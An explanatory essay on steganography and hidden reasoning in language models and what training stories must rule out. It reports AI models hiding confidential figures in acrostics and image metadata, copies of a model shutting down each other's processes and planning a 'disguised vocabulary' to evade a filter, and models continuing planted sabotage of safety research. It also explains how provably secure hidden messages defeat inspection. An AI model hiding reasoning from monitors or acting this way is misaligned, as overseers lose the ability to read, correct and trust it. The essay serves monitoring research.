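# Steganography and hidden reasoning in AI systems: what a training story must rule out

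## Training stories and the assumption that a model's text can be read

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. AI safety researchers worry about a version of it in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, usually with another model's help, to look for signs of bad behaviour. If the text can carry information or reasoning that its readers miss, this check is weaker than it looks, and so is any safety argument that relies on it.

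### How developers train a language model

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to imitate text. It takes in a stretch of writing and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training drives down is

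−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

summed over a vast body of text, where xₜ is the token at position t. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. Still, a network that does well on it has picked up grammar, facts and much of the way people reason on paper.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes high-reward attempts more likely. At first the rewards came mostly from human ratings. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes, points out that models were then trained almost entirely on text that people had written or judged.

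Reasoning models changed that. Developers let the model write at length before it answers, then reward it for correct answers. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, dates the company's first convincing results to mid-2023. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model it released in September 2026, this training teaches models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

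Given a problem x, the model writes reasoning text z, then uses both to produce a final answer y. Training raises the expected value of a reward R(x, y). In the pure form of the method, the reward does not depend on z, so training shapes z only through its effect on y, much as it shapes the network's internal activity. Korbak and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because reasoning that isn't graded on how acceptable it looks may reveal things the final answer would not, such as an intention to misbehave. But the same reward gives the model no reason to keep z readable.

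### Why people read the chain of thought

The text z is the chain of thought, which a language model writes while working on a task, before its final answer. Models write it mainly because it improves their performance, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) observes, and its second use is that others can read it. A monitor is a person or model that reads another model's text to find unwanted behaviour. When a monitor flags something, the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer one or investigate further.

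Reading a model's reasoning has worked often enough to be worth protecting. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning when they misbehaved. Actions alone can be much harder to interpret. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test. An observer who saw only its actions could not tell for certain whether it was holding back or lacked the ability.

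The architecture of current models also gives a reason to expect their reasoning to show up in the text. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. As the network processes text, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from a high layer can reach a low one only if the model writes a token, which then enters the network at the bottom. Because the number of layers is fixed, any sufficiently long chain of sequential steps has to pass through the written text somewhere.

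Korbak and colleagues combine this fact with an observation about language into what they call the externalized reasoning property. For sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. The first half follows from the architecture and would hold even if nobody could decode the tokens. The second half is a result of pretraining on human writing, and further training can erode it. The property also doesn't cover all of a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that, even on a hard task, the text might contain only benign-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden.

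Fewer tasks now count as "sufficiently difficult". OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models could, and that its chain of thought is substantially less useful to monitors. Most of the decline comes from shorter chains that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and in several tests the gap largely closes when the chains are longer. The trend seems likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI's researchers call these imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their text as they grow more intelligent. The AI Security Institute, a British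 government body, reached a similar view from its own testing of models before release in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

### What a training story contains

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed training stories as a way to examine any plan for training a safe AI system. Hubinger had earlier judged such plans by asking, among other things, whether the training objective was a good one and whether the model would really pursue it. Those questions suit some plans badly, since a plan need not aim at a model that pursues an objective at all. A training story starts instead from the model the developer hopes to get. It consists of a training goal, which describes how the desired model works inside and why any model of that kind would be safe and useful, and a training rationale, which gives the reasons to expect the training process to yield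 such a model. Each has two parts. Hubinger's introductory example is a network that learns to recognise cats in photographs:

| Part of the story | What it has to supply | The cat classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Goal specification | A description of how the desired model works inside | The network picks out cats by the sort of visual cues that people use |
| Goal desirability | Why every model of that kind is safe and does the job | Such cues are enough to sort pictures, and they involve no planning and no aims in the world |
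| Rationale constraints | What any model that comes out of training must satisfy, and why the desired model can satisfy it | The network must label the training pictures correctly and fit the chosen architecture |
| Rationale nudges | Why training should arrive at the desired model and not at another that satisfies the constraints | Human-like cues are a simple way to label the pictures, and training tends towards simple solutions |

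The nudges are there because constraints almost never single out one model. A network that plans ahead and values classifying cats as an end in itself could also label every training picture correctly, and it would be far more worrying. The example also shows that evidence can overturn a training story's claims. Image classifiers rely on different cues from the ones humans use, so this story was partly wrong.

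Hubinger judges a story for an advanced system on four criteria. It has goal alignment if every model that meets the goal would be good for the world, and goal competitiveness if such a model would be capable enough that others do not make it obsolete. It has rationale alignment if the training would produce a model that meets the goal. It has rationale competitiveness if the training does not need far more computing power or data than rival methods, since a method that does may go unused. Hubinger also wants to know how sensitive a story is to error. If one assumption is slightly off, the result may be a harmless failure or a catastrophe, and a good story makes clear which to expect.

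A goal that describes only what the model should do is not enough. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* applied the scheme to an early OpenAI plan to train an AI system to do alignment research. Its main criticism was that the plan described the assistant's intended behaviour but not what algorithm might produce it. The post conceded that this might be harsh, because a weak assistant could perhaps be safe to use before anyone understood how it worked, and could then help people understand stronger ones. That reply has some force, but it still requires a separate argument that the weak assistant is safe, and the obvious candidate is that its reasoning looks fine when we read it.

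### Two models behind the same text

The desirability part of a training story is the claim that every model that meets the training goal, including ones the developer never thought of, is safe. One unsafe model that meets the goal is enough to refute it.

Suppose a developer's goal is a coding agent whose chain of thought contains no plan to do harm. Two agents receive the same crashing program. Both write that the function fails on empty lists and needs a check at the top, and both add the check. The first agent uses those words as working memory and derives the repair from them. The second agent's network computes the repair without using the sentence about empty lists, in a way that depends on whether anybody is likely to inspect the code. As long as the two agents write the same reasoning and the same repairs on every training problem, they earn the same reward, and a monitor that reads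 only the text cannot distinguish them. They behave differently later, on a problem where nobody will inspect the code.

Both agents meet the goal, so the goal is too weak. The developer can tighten it by asking for an agent whose chain of thought contains the reasoning that determines its actions. This excludes the second agent and makes the desirability argument far easier, but it makes the rationale harder. The developer must now explain why training would produce the first agent, and can't do so by pointing to the reward, because both agents score the same. The explanation must instead rest on the tendency to use plain language that a model acquires in pretraining, the limits on what a network can work out without writing, or checks of the network's internals.

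Milder cases of the second agent already exist. In some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI makes a controlled change to the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and has a monitor judge whether the change influenced the answer. On one set of health queries, the change shifted the model's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that appeared unrelated to it. That rationale would seem plausible to a reader but mislead them about what had influenced the answer.

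### Simmons's prisoners

In the coding example, the text left out the reasoning that mattered. A model could also include that reasoning in its text but hide it from the reader through steganography. Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content.

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, gave the problem its classic form in 1983. Two accomplices in a crime sit in widely separated cells and want to coordinate an escape. They can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows this in the hope of passing off a forged or altered message as genuine, but only if every message is open to inspection and looks innocuous. The prisoners accept these terms because they otherwise couldn't communicate at all. So they need what Simmons called a subliminal channel, a secret line of communication inside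 messages that the warden reads in full. Because they expect forgeries, they also need a way to tell which messages are real.

Wartime and postal censors have faced the warden's problem in practice. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The two versions mean the same thing to an ordinary reader, so the choice of word had presumably carried the hidden message.

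With a language model, the monitor takes the warden's place, and the sender and receiver can be the same network. The model writes a token and then reads it back at the next step, so it can in principle pass information to itself through text that a monitor is also reading. A person can express hunger in a dozen ways, and the choice among them, like the choice of punctuation or word order, can carry information without changing the apparent content. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a 2022 post that set out this possibility, stresses that a model, unlike the prisoners, could come to hide information in its text without any intention to deceive or any notion of what its reader knows, because training happened to reward the pattern.

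Current models can hide information that they already have. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on SHADE-Arena, which pairs an ordinary task with a covert one. In one scenario, both models hid the same confidential first-quarter figures in a conference recap. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, and a monitor caught it more often. Sol was subtler and used acrostics, image metadata and captions. Working through a problem in text that disguises the reasoning is harder than hiding a few numbers, and OpenAI's evaluations indicate that Astra cannot do it. That result is reassuring, but it covers only one model and the tests its developer thought to run, while a training story must also cover models that do not exist yet.

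### The claim and how it could fail

Many training stories for language models depend, openly or not, on the claim that a trained model's text contains or reveals the reasoning that matters for safety. Text can do one without the other. The prisoners' letters contain the escape plan without revealing it to the warden, while a stray remark about cheating on a test can reveal a plan that the model worked out almost entirely inside the network.

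Some arguments need a stronger version of the claim than others. Korbak and colleagues want monitoring as an additional layer of safety, so the text can leave out a good deal and still be useful. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. A training story that rests its whole case for safety on the text needs a stronger claim, because its goal must hold for every model that fits.

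Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, break the reliance on text into a chain of five conditions. The chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning; it must be in readable human language; it must reflect the computation that the model performed; the monitor must catch harmful behaviour; and reading the text must add something to watching the model's actions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) regards missing information as the most acute kind of failure, since a better monitor cannot recover what the text does not hold. Put in terms of what the model and its reader do, the claim fails if any of the following happens:

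- The model does the reasoning inside the network and never writes it out (latent reasoning).
- The model writes an explanation that does not match the causes of its answer (unfaithful reasoning).
- The model works through the problem in text that readers cannot follow but that makes no pretence of innocence (encoded reasoning).
- The model hides information it already has inside innocent-looking text (steganographic messaging).
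- The model works through one problem in text that appears to be about something else (steganographic reasoning).
- The model states the relevant reasoning in plain words, and the monitor misses it.

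## Kinds of hidden reasoning and how they differ

The first five failures on that list can look alike in a transcript, so it helps to put one harmless puzzle through all of them. A lamp starts off, somebody presses its switch seven times, and a language model has to say whether the lamp ends up on. (It does.)

### One puzzle, hidden five ways

Latent reasoning is computation inside the network that the model never writes out. Here the model writes only the answer, "on". This alone is no cause for suspicion, because every word a model produces comes from computation that nobody sees, and a short puzzle may not need any written steps.

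Unfaithful reasoning is a written explanation that does not match what caused the answer. Suppose the puzzle comes with a stray note that reads "answer: on". The model follows the note, then writes out a count of the seven presses, though the count had no effect on its choice. A reader who checked the count would find no mistake. The explanation is still unfaithful, because the answer would have changed if the note had read "off", but not if the count had contained a mistake.

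In encoded reasoning, the model works through the problem in text that readers can see is odd but cannot understand, because it is not disguised as ordinary writing. The model writes "zub kel zub kel zub kel zub", one word per press, and takes its answer from the last word.

In steganographic messaging, the model hides information it already has inside innocent-looking text. For example, after the model has solved the puzzle, somebody asks it for a soup recipe. It lists carrots before onions, an order that means "on" to a reader who knows the code.

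In steganographic reasoning, the model works through one problem in text that appears to be about something else. The recipe now has seven vegetables, one for each press, with orange meaning on and green meaning off: carrots, leeks, pumpkin, peas, sweet potato, spinach, squash. The model checks the colour of the previous vegetable and picks the other colour for the next, so the list serves as its scratchpad while still reading as a plausible soup recipe.

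Messaging and reasoning can produce the same seven vegetables. They differ in what the text does for the model. Write sₜ for the state of the lamp after press t. A model that reasons through its text recovers the previous state from the words it has already written, then updates it:

sₜ = f(D(z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), xₜ),

where the z's are the words so far, D is the rule for decoding them and xₜ is the latest press. A model that only sends a message gets sₜ from its prompt or from computation inside the network, and the words merely carry it.

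Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, test for the difference by altering one value in the model's own text. The error should spread to later values if the model is reading its text back, but a model that computes the values internally should recover the true ones. In many failed attempts, models encoded the first few values correctly and did no better than chance after that. Schulz and colleagues think the models had worked out the early steps internally and then written them down, which is messaging, though it can look like the start of hidden reasoning.

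None of the five definitions requires a motive. A model can skip the working because the problem is short, or give a stock justification because people do. Its notation can become unreadable because training didn't reward readability. Even steganography, as defined here, requires only that the text look innocent to an observer, so a model can meet the definition without scheming.

### The same words with other meanings

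Papers use these terms inconsistently, so comparing their headlines can mislead readers about what they have shown. Some call all encoded reasoning steganographic. Schulz and colleagues point out that Skaf and colleagues applied the label in 2025 to reasoning that was illegible but undisguised. Other papers treat steganography as one kind of encoded reasoning, or treat both as kinds of unfaithfulness.

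The choice of word affects how alarming a result seems. Experimenters have found both steganographic messaging and encoded reasoning in models they trained against a monitor. Either result can be loosely described as "models learn to reason steganographically", but nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, and Schulz and colleagues say nobody had demonstrated it before their own experiments.

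### A code that nobody intended

The 2022 post *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, by A. Ray, explains step by step how training could produce a code by accident. This could happen because language offers many equivalent wordings, which Ray calls its null space, and training favours anything that improves a model's score.

Ray imagines a model that answers a chain of multiple-choice questions. The first step includes a hint about the right answers, which the developer then removes. The developer samples many chains of thought, keeps the successful ones and trains the model on them. At first the model chooses among equivalent wordings at random, but some of those choices will happen to correlate with the hint in the successful chains. Training on those chains strengthens the correlation, and later steps come to depend on it.

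The developer also penalises the model for straying from ordinary writing. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model π and the original model π₀:

Σ π(z) log [π(z) / π₀(z)],

summed over possible texts z. Ray at first suggested that a code could hide where this penalty doesn't reach. A commenter objected that it reaches everywhere. If the original model writes "big" and "large" equally often, and the trained model always writes "big" when the hint is A, then it pays log 2, or about 0.69, for that choice, even though the two words mean the same to a reader. Ray agreed, but replied that the code would settle where it was cheapest. A word that the original model would pick one time in a thousand costs about 6.9, ten times as much. So the pressure favours the places where the original model was already undecided, which are also the places where a reader would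 notice least. And since any useful training increases the divergence, the developer can't easily tell which part of the increase is a code.

Another objection from the same discussion was that a model might change what it writes about more easily than its choice of synonyms, because networks learn grammar and word patterns more firmly than ideas. That would leave the information where a monitor could find it. A third objection was that a model may have no reason to hide anything. If it knows a useful fact at the first step, it can state the fact in plain language and use it later.

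This last point limits the argument considerably. Under Ray's mechanism, training can produce a code without a deceiver, but only if hiding information is rewarded more than stating it openly. A wording must also happen to correlate with the hint, and a later step must happen to respond to that wording, since the correlation is useless until then. Ray offered the post as a hypothesis and sketched an experiment to test it. The mechanism matters for a training story because it means that "our model has no wish to deceive us" isn't enough to rule out steganography.

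### Swapped words

The definitions are easy to apply to the soup example but harder to apply to real transcripts. In an experiment by Skaf and colleagues, a model that lost reward for using certain words in its reasoning learned to write other words in their place. The researchers described what the model had learned as a steganographic encoding scheme.

Artem Karpov, who researches hidden reasoning in language models, objects that this is an open cipher. In one example the model wrote "R" and "L" instead of "right" and "left". The letters are in plain view and are not disguised as anything else. Karpov suggests that a monitor could interrupt the chain of thought there and ask the model what the letters stand for.

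Karpov's reasoning draws on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, under which designers assume that the opponent has everything except the secret key. If the monitor can run the same model on the same text and read off the meaning, there was no secret key. I would not rely heavily on this as a practical safeguard if the model could give a false answer. But Karpov seems right about the definition, and Schulz and colleagues make the same distinction.

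Whether a substitution counts as steganography depends on the surrounding text as well as the code. If a model solving a maze writes "tea" for left and "coffee" for right, the words are obviously out of place. In a plan for running a café, the same words could encode the same directions without seeming unusual.

Reasoning can also remain readable when a model intends to hide it, as shown by an incident in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. (The two share one underlying model, and Fable 5 is the general release, with extra safeguards.) Several copies of Mythos 5 working on maths problems accidentally ended up in the same directory and began shutting down one another's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was scanning their reasoning and stopping them, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". They stated this plan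 in readable text, and Anthropic's monitoring found it.

Models can often avoid a word when told to. In tests by the AI Security Institute that Anthropic published in the same document, Mythos 5 obeyed restrictions on its chain of thought 64% of the time, compared with 78% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. Leaving out a word is much simpler than building a code, but it is one of the skills a model would need to build one.

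### Odd words in o3's reasoning

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its chain of thought. Schoen and colleagues reported this in a 2025 study of how to train models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims). They found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text, according to the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on whether reasoning text is drifting away from English. The odd words were more common on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, than in the tests for scheming. This counts against the idea that o3 used them mainly to conceal bad intentions.

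The words were encoded reasoning if they had private meanings that helped o3 solve problems. If they were filler, they hid no reasoning but still made the text harder to monitor. In one informal test, o3 ignored some of the odd words when a user put them into a prompt, but remarked on the word salad when the user tried other random words. This hints that the odd words were filler, but a model may treat a word in its prompt differently from the same word in its own reasoning.

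People who have studied the transcripts disagree about the cause. One explanation is that o3's style drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for sounding human. Another is a poor training set-up, which would explain why models from other companies stayed closer to ordinary English. One of the researchers behind the 2025 study argues in the same discussion that the worst repetition came from later safety training, which acted directly on the chain of thought. Before that stage, o3's vocabulary had already shifted, but its text read more like private shorthand. Those earlier samples make it more likely that drift caused the shorthand, but less likely that it caused the endless "disclaim". The shorthand is the greater concern for monitoring, because OpenAI found that o3 also reasoned more about grading and oversight as its capabilities training went on.

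Later testing did not reproduce the results for DeepSeek's R1 in Arun Jose's 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which had seemed to show that the problem was widespread. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the test with Jose's code, on 100 GPQA questions with three attempts at each, but used a different hosting company for R1. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no answer scored above 5, whereas about a fifth had scored 7 or more in the original data.

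The gibberish hadn't helped R1, either. On the questions where its original reasoning was least legible, R1 was wrong 78% of the time with the original host and 48% with the new one. Jose accepted that a bad set-up had contaminated the results, but pointed out that illegible reasoning could still be better than none. Researchers could therefore mistake the output of a badly served model for a private language.

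### Illegible reasoning in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic had better access to its own model, Mythos 5. During training, it used automated tools to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts, and its researchers reviewed the summaries. In a few training environments, the model's reasoning became illegible over long attempts, filling with invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis. It usually returned to a normal style shortly before the model used a tool or replied to a person.

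A card puzzle produced the most extreme cases. Near the end of training, most long attempts at it began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible. The published sample strings together card symbols, arrows, hyphens and skulls. Parts of it look like notes on the game. For example, "K♣→t2" presumably means moving the king of clubs to the second column. If so, this is encoded reasoning in the sense used here, with no attempt at disguise. But Anthropic doesn't report altering the notes to see whether the moves changed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the text affected the model's moves.

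Outside those environments the effect was milder. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning as generally denser and more jargon-filled than that of earlier models, but only rarely almost completely illegible. It also ran about 2,900 test sessions per model, each usually containing many conversations, and had another model score them. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher for illegible reasoning than Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6. However, on maths and physics questions with known solution methods, it wrote down the method about as often as other recent Claude models.

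Anthropic doesn't say what caused the illegible text. It discloses that technical errors exposed the chain of thought to training pressure in a small fraction of episodes, but it doesn't connect the two. The length of the attempts suggests a simpler possibility, that the model was rewarded for solving the puzzle and only the model had to be able to use its notes. Tool calls and replies have to be readable to work, which could explain the return to normal prose at the end without any concealment.

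Whether reasoning is legible also depends on the reader. In one transcript, Mythos 5 used a Chinese word for "prove" in an English sentence, which would make the sentence harder to read for some monitors but not others. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) argues that developers should assess reasoning text partly by how it affects weaker models that read it. This suits safety monitoring, where the monitor may well be smaller and cheaper than the model it monitors.

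### Measuring unfaithful explanations

An unfaithful explanation is harder to notice than illegible text. To detect one, researchers usually add a hint to a question, check that it changed the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind in 2025. According to the summary in *TRACE* (2026), reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used only a minority of the time.

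A model can easily use a hint without mentioning it, because using a hint takes almost no computation, unlike long reasoning that has to pass through the text. So the result shows that a chain of thought can leave out a decisive influence, but not that it could leave out a long plan.

The test has also become harder to repeat. Anthropic skipped tests of this type for Mythos 5 because planted changes had barely affected the behaviour of its recent models, leaving too little to measure. It relied instead on its scored test sessions, where unfaithful reasoning in Mythos 5 was about as common as in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and much less common than in Sonnet 4.6. However, that score records whether the reasoning would surprise someone who had seen only the model's visible output, and does not directly measure what caused the answer.

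The AI Security Institute supplied the most striking figures of 2026. Its testers wrote the opening of a transcript in which the model was already sabotaging AI safety research, then let the model continue. Mythos 5 actively carried on in 14% of cases, against 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Where models carried on and the planted opening included reasoning, the institute looked for a mismatch between the reasoning and the output:

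| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Reasoning and output did not match, among those continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 14% | 69% |
| Mythos Preview | 2% | 68% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 15% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 0% |

The institute treats the mismatch as a sign of covert behaviour. The reasoning may still have been faithful, since a model can state its real purpose in its reasoning and conceal it in its output. In that case, the developer needs a monitor that reads the reasoning. The openings were also artificial, and the models may never encounter anything like them in use.

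### What each kind breaks in a training story

Latent reasoning means that a model doesn't have to write down everything that matters. If a training goal requires all safety-relevant reasoning to appear in the text, even an honest model will not meet it on problems that the network can solve without writing out the steps. The training story then needs a limit on how much the network can work out without writing, and an argument that serious harm requires more reasoning than that.

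When reasoning is unfaithful, the text is readable but doesn't explain the model's behaviour. A developer then can't infer from good stated reasons that the model acts for good reasons, and the case for the training goal being desirable usually depends on that inference. Rewarding explanations for being convincing would make this worse, because a false but convincing explanation can earn as much reward as a true one.

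Encoded reasoning undermines a rationale that relies on habits from pretraining to keep the text in plain language. But it is visible to the monitor, so a developer who tracks legibility can stop training, discard the model or refuse to rely on the text. A training story can therefore still hold if it specifies in advance what the developer will do on finding encoded reasoning. Developers will be tempted to penalise the strange text until it looks normal, but that may remove the warning without stopping the encoded reasoning.

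Steganographic messaging defeats precautions that depend on keeping information from some copies or steps of a model. A developer might show a secret to only one copy, or remove a hint between steps, and assume that the other copies or later steps don't have it. A hidden message can pass it on. Such messages don't by themselves give the model a place to work out a long plan, because the sender must already have the information it sends.

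Steganographic reasoning would be the most damaging kind of hidden reasoning. When a network can't do a task internally, a developer can argue that any dangerous reasoning would have to appear in the text, so if none appears, the model isn't doing it. Schulz and colleagues identify steganographic reasoning as essentially the only thing this argument has to rule out. If a model can encode plans for a theft in a soup recipe, a transcript that contains only recipes is no longer evidence that it isn't planning one. A training goal that describes only the text would also be met by a model that hides its plans this way.

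## Measuring hidden information by who can use it

To rule out a model that hides things in its text, a developer first needs a way to tell whether a text hides anything. Long before language models wrote out their reasoning, cryptographers defined a hidden message as secure if an observer, called the warden, cannot tell the text that carries it from innocent text.

### Telling hidden messages from innocent text

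The cryptographer Christian Cachin made this idea exact in 1998. Write P₀(z) for the probability of a text z in innocent correspondence, and P₁(z) for its probability in correspondence that carries hidden messages. A scheme for hiding messages is ε-secure if

D(P₀ ‖ P₁) = Σ P₀(z) log [P₀(z) / P₁(z)] ≤ ε,

summed over possible texts. The left side is the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence that developers use to keep a trained model close to ordinary writing. To compute it, take an innocent text, divide its probability in innocent correspondence by its probability in the other kind, and take the logarithm. The average over innocent texts is zero only if the two kinds of correspondence have exactly the same distribution.

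ε limits how accurately any warden can detect hidden messages. Suppose half the letters carry messages and the warden has to sort them. Guessing gets half of them right, and a standard inequality caps the accuracy of any method at ½ + ½√(ε/2). If ε is 0.02, the warden can't do better than 55% by inspecting the letters. If ε is zero, the scheme is perfectly secure, and inspecting them is no better than guessing.

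Cachin's warden knows the distribution of innocent messages and has unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) uses a more realistic warden and defines security through a game. The warden first draws as many innocent messages as it likes. It then gets a second source, which produces either more innocent messages or messages with hidden contents, and has to decide which. The scheme is secure if no warden with a feasible amount of computing power does noticeably better than chance.

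Such schemes exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. In one, the sender and receiver share a secret rule that assigns a bit to each message. The sender draws innocent messages until one has the next hidden bit, then sends that message. The warden sees only messages from the innocent source, and the choice among them looks random to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

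The proof assumes that the sender can return to the same point in a conversation and independently sample another message, as often as necessary. Hopper and colleagues warn that a person may be unable to do this, and that a real warden would exploit this limitation. A language model comes much closer to meeting the assumption, since software can return it to the same point and sample another continuation. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford also prove, in the journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, that secure steganography requires the ability to sample innocent messages.

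### Messages that inspection cannot find

Perfect security is possible for any known distribution of innocent text, as Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) showed in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*. Encryption first turns the message into bits that look like coin tosses. If an innocent writer uses "big" and "large" equally often, the sender can write "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. Because the encrypted bits are random, each word still turns up half the time, and the relative entropy is zero. (Ray's model paid a penalty for a similar code because its choice of word followed the hint directly, with no random key in between.)

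If the innocent writer prefers "big" three times out of four, the sender writes "big" for every 0 and tosses a coin between the two words for every 1. The overall proportions again match the innocent writer's, but the message is slower because the receiver can be sure of the bit after "large" and not after "big". Mathematicians call such a pairing of two distributions a coupling. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, and that the coupling with the least entropy, or overall randomness, passes the most information. When they used the early language model GPT-2 as the innocent writer, the divergence they measured was about as small as the computer's arithmetic could resolve.

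Their method makes some errors in transmission and is too slow to use comfortably with a language model's full vocabulary, according to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026). It also requires a shared key and exact knowledge of the innocent distribution. Because people designed it, it is no evidence that a model would learn anything similar. But it does refute the claim, which a training story might otherwise rely on, that a sufficiently careful reader could always find a hidden message in the text.

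### No sample of innocent reasoning

Even an imperfect scheme is hard to detect in a model's reasoning, because the classical tests only work if the tester knows what innocent text looks like. A prison warden can learn this from other inmates' letters, but a developer can't collect a sample of innocent reasoning without already knowing which transcripts are innocent, which is what the test is supposed to determine.

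In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out this circularity and add that using another model's transcripts would not solve it, because normal reasoning varies widely between models and training methods. Transcripts from the same model before reinforcement learning aren't a clean reference either, because training also changes a model's reasoning in legitimate ways.

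In practice, researchers often ask another model whether a transcript looks suspicious or illegible. This check can miss a perfectly secure hidden message, because such a message looks normal. It can also flag text that hides nothing. The odd words in o3's reasoning, for example, may have been filler.

### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose watching what readers do with the text. People usually hide messages to achieve some further goal. Simmons's prisoners want to escape, and a model that hides its reasoning from a monitor presumably does so because the reasoning helps it earn reward. If the hidden content is useful, a reader who can decode it should make better decisions than one who can't.

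To turn this into a measurement, the developer chooses a question X with a known right answer Y, and a score u for each possible answer. Let Z be the suspect text, and let V be the set of methods that a particular reader can use to get from the question and the text to an answer. The best average score that this reader can achieve with the text is

U(Y | X, Z) = max E[u(Y, d(X, Z))],

where the maximum runs over the methods d in V. U(Y | X) is the best score without the text. The usable information in the text is the difference:

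I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, I is the gain in accuracy from reading the text. It can't be negative, because a reader can ignore the text.

This definition adapts work by Xu and colleagues from 2020. Unlike Shannon's classical measure of information, it accounts for how hard a text is to decode. A report in French contains the same Shannon information for everyone, but no usable information for readers who know only English.

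The next step is to compare two readers. The receiver is the one who may know the code, and when the concern is hidden reasoning, it is the same model that wrote the text. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. The steganographic gap is how much more usable information the text holds for the receiver:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap,

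Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec,

which is the share of the text's value to the receiver that the sentinel fails to get. At 0 the sentinel benefits just as much, and at 1 it gets nothing. The ratio makes sense only if the text helps the receiver to begin with.

The classical definition is a special case. Suppose the question is whether a text carries a hidden message, half of the texts carry one, and the receiver can always tell. The receiver's accuracy rises from ½ to 1, so I_rec is ½. A sentinel with unlimited computing power can reach an accuracy of (1 + T)/2, where T is the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Its gain is T/2, so the normalised gap is 1 − T. A perfectly secure scheme has T = 0 and therefore a gap of 1. To measure the gap for other questions, the developer needs the right answers but no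 sample of innocent text.

### Coin flips in code

Anwar and colleagues checked the measure on models whose codes they already knew. They trained three copies of a three-billion-parameter language model to track a coin through a series of flips, a task borrowed from Skaf and colleagues. The first copy could reason in ordinary words. The other two lost reward for writing "heads" or "tails", and their prompts gave them substitutes. One wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, while the other could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Because the researchers supplied the codes, the experiment doesn't test whether models invent codes on their own.

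Each model then had to answer at once, without further reasoning, both with and without a transcript. Transcripts from the four-word model raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. They raised the accuracy of the Sun-and-Moon model by 37 points, so with that model as sentinel the normalised gap was

1 − 0.37 / 0.52 ≈ 0.29.

When the sentinel was the model that knew none of the code words, the gap was 0.92, which means the sentinel gained only about 4 points from the same text. When the receiver and sentinel were identical models, the gap was about zero, as it should be.

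The number of code words a sentinel lacked does not explain these results. The gap was 0.29 when the Sun-and-Moon model lacked two of the four-word model's code words, but 0.70 when the model without a code lacked two of the Sun-and-Moon model's. The first gap was probably smaller because the sentinel could read part of each transcript and infer the rest, whereas the second sentinel knew none of the code words.

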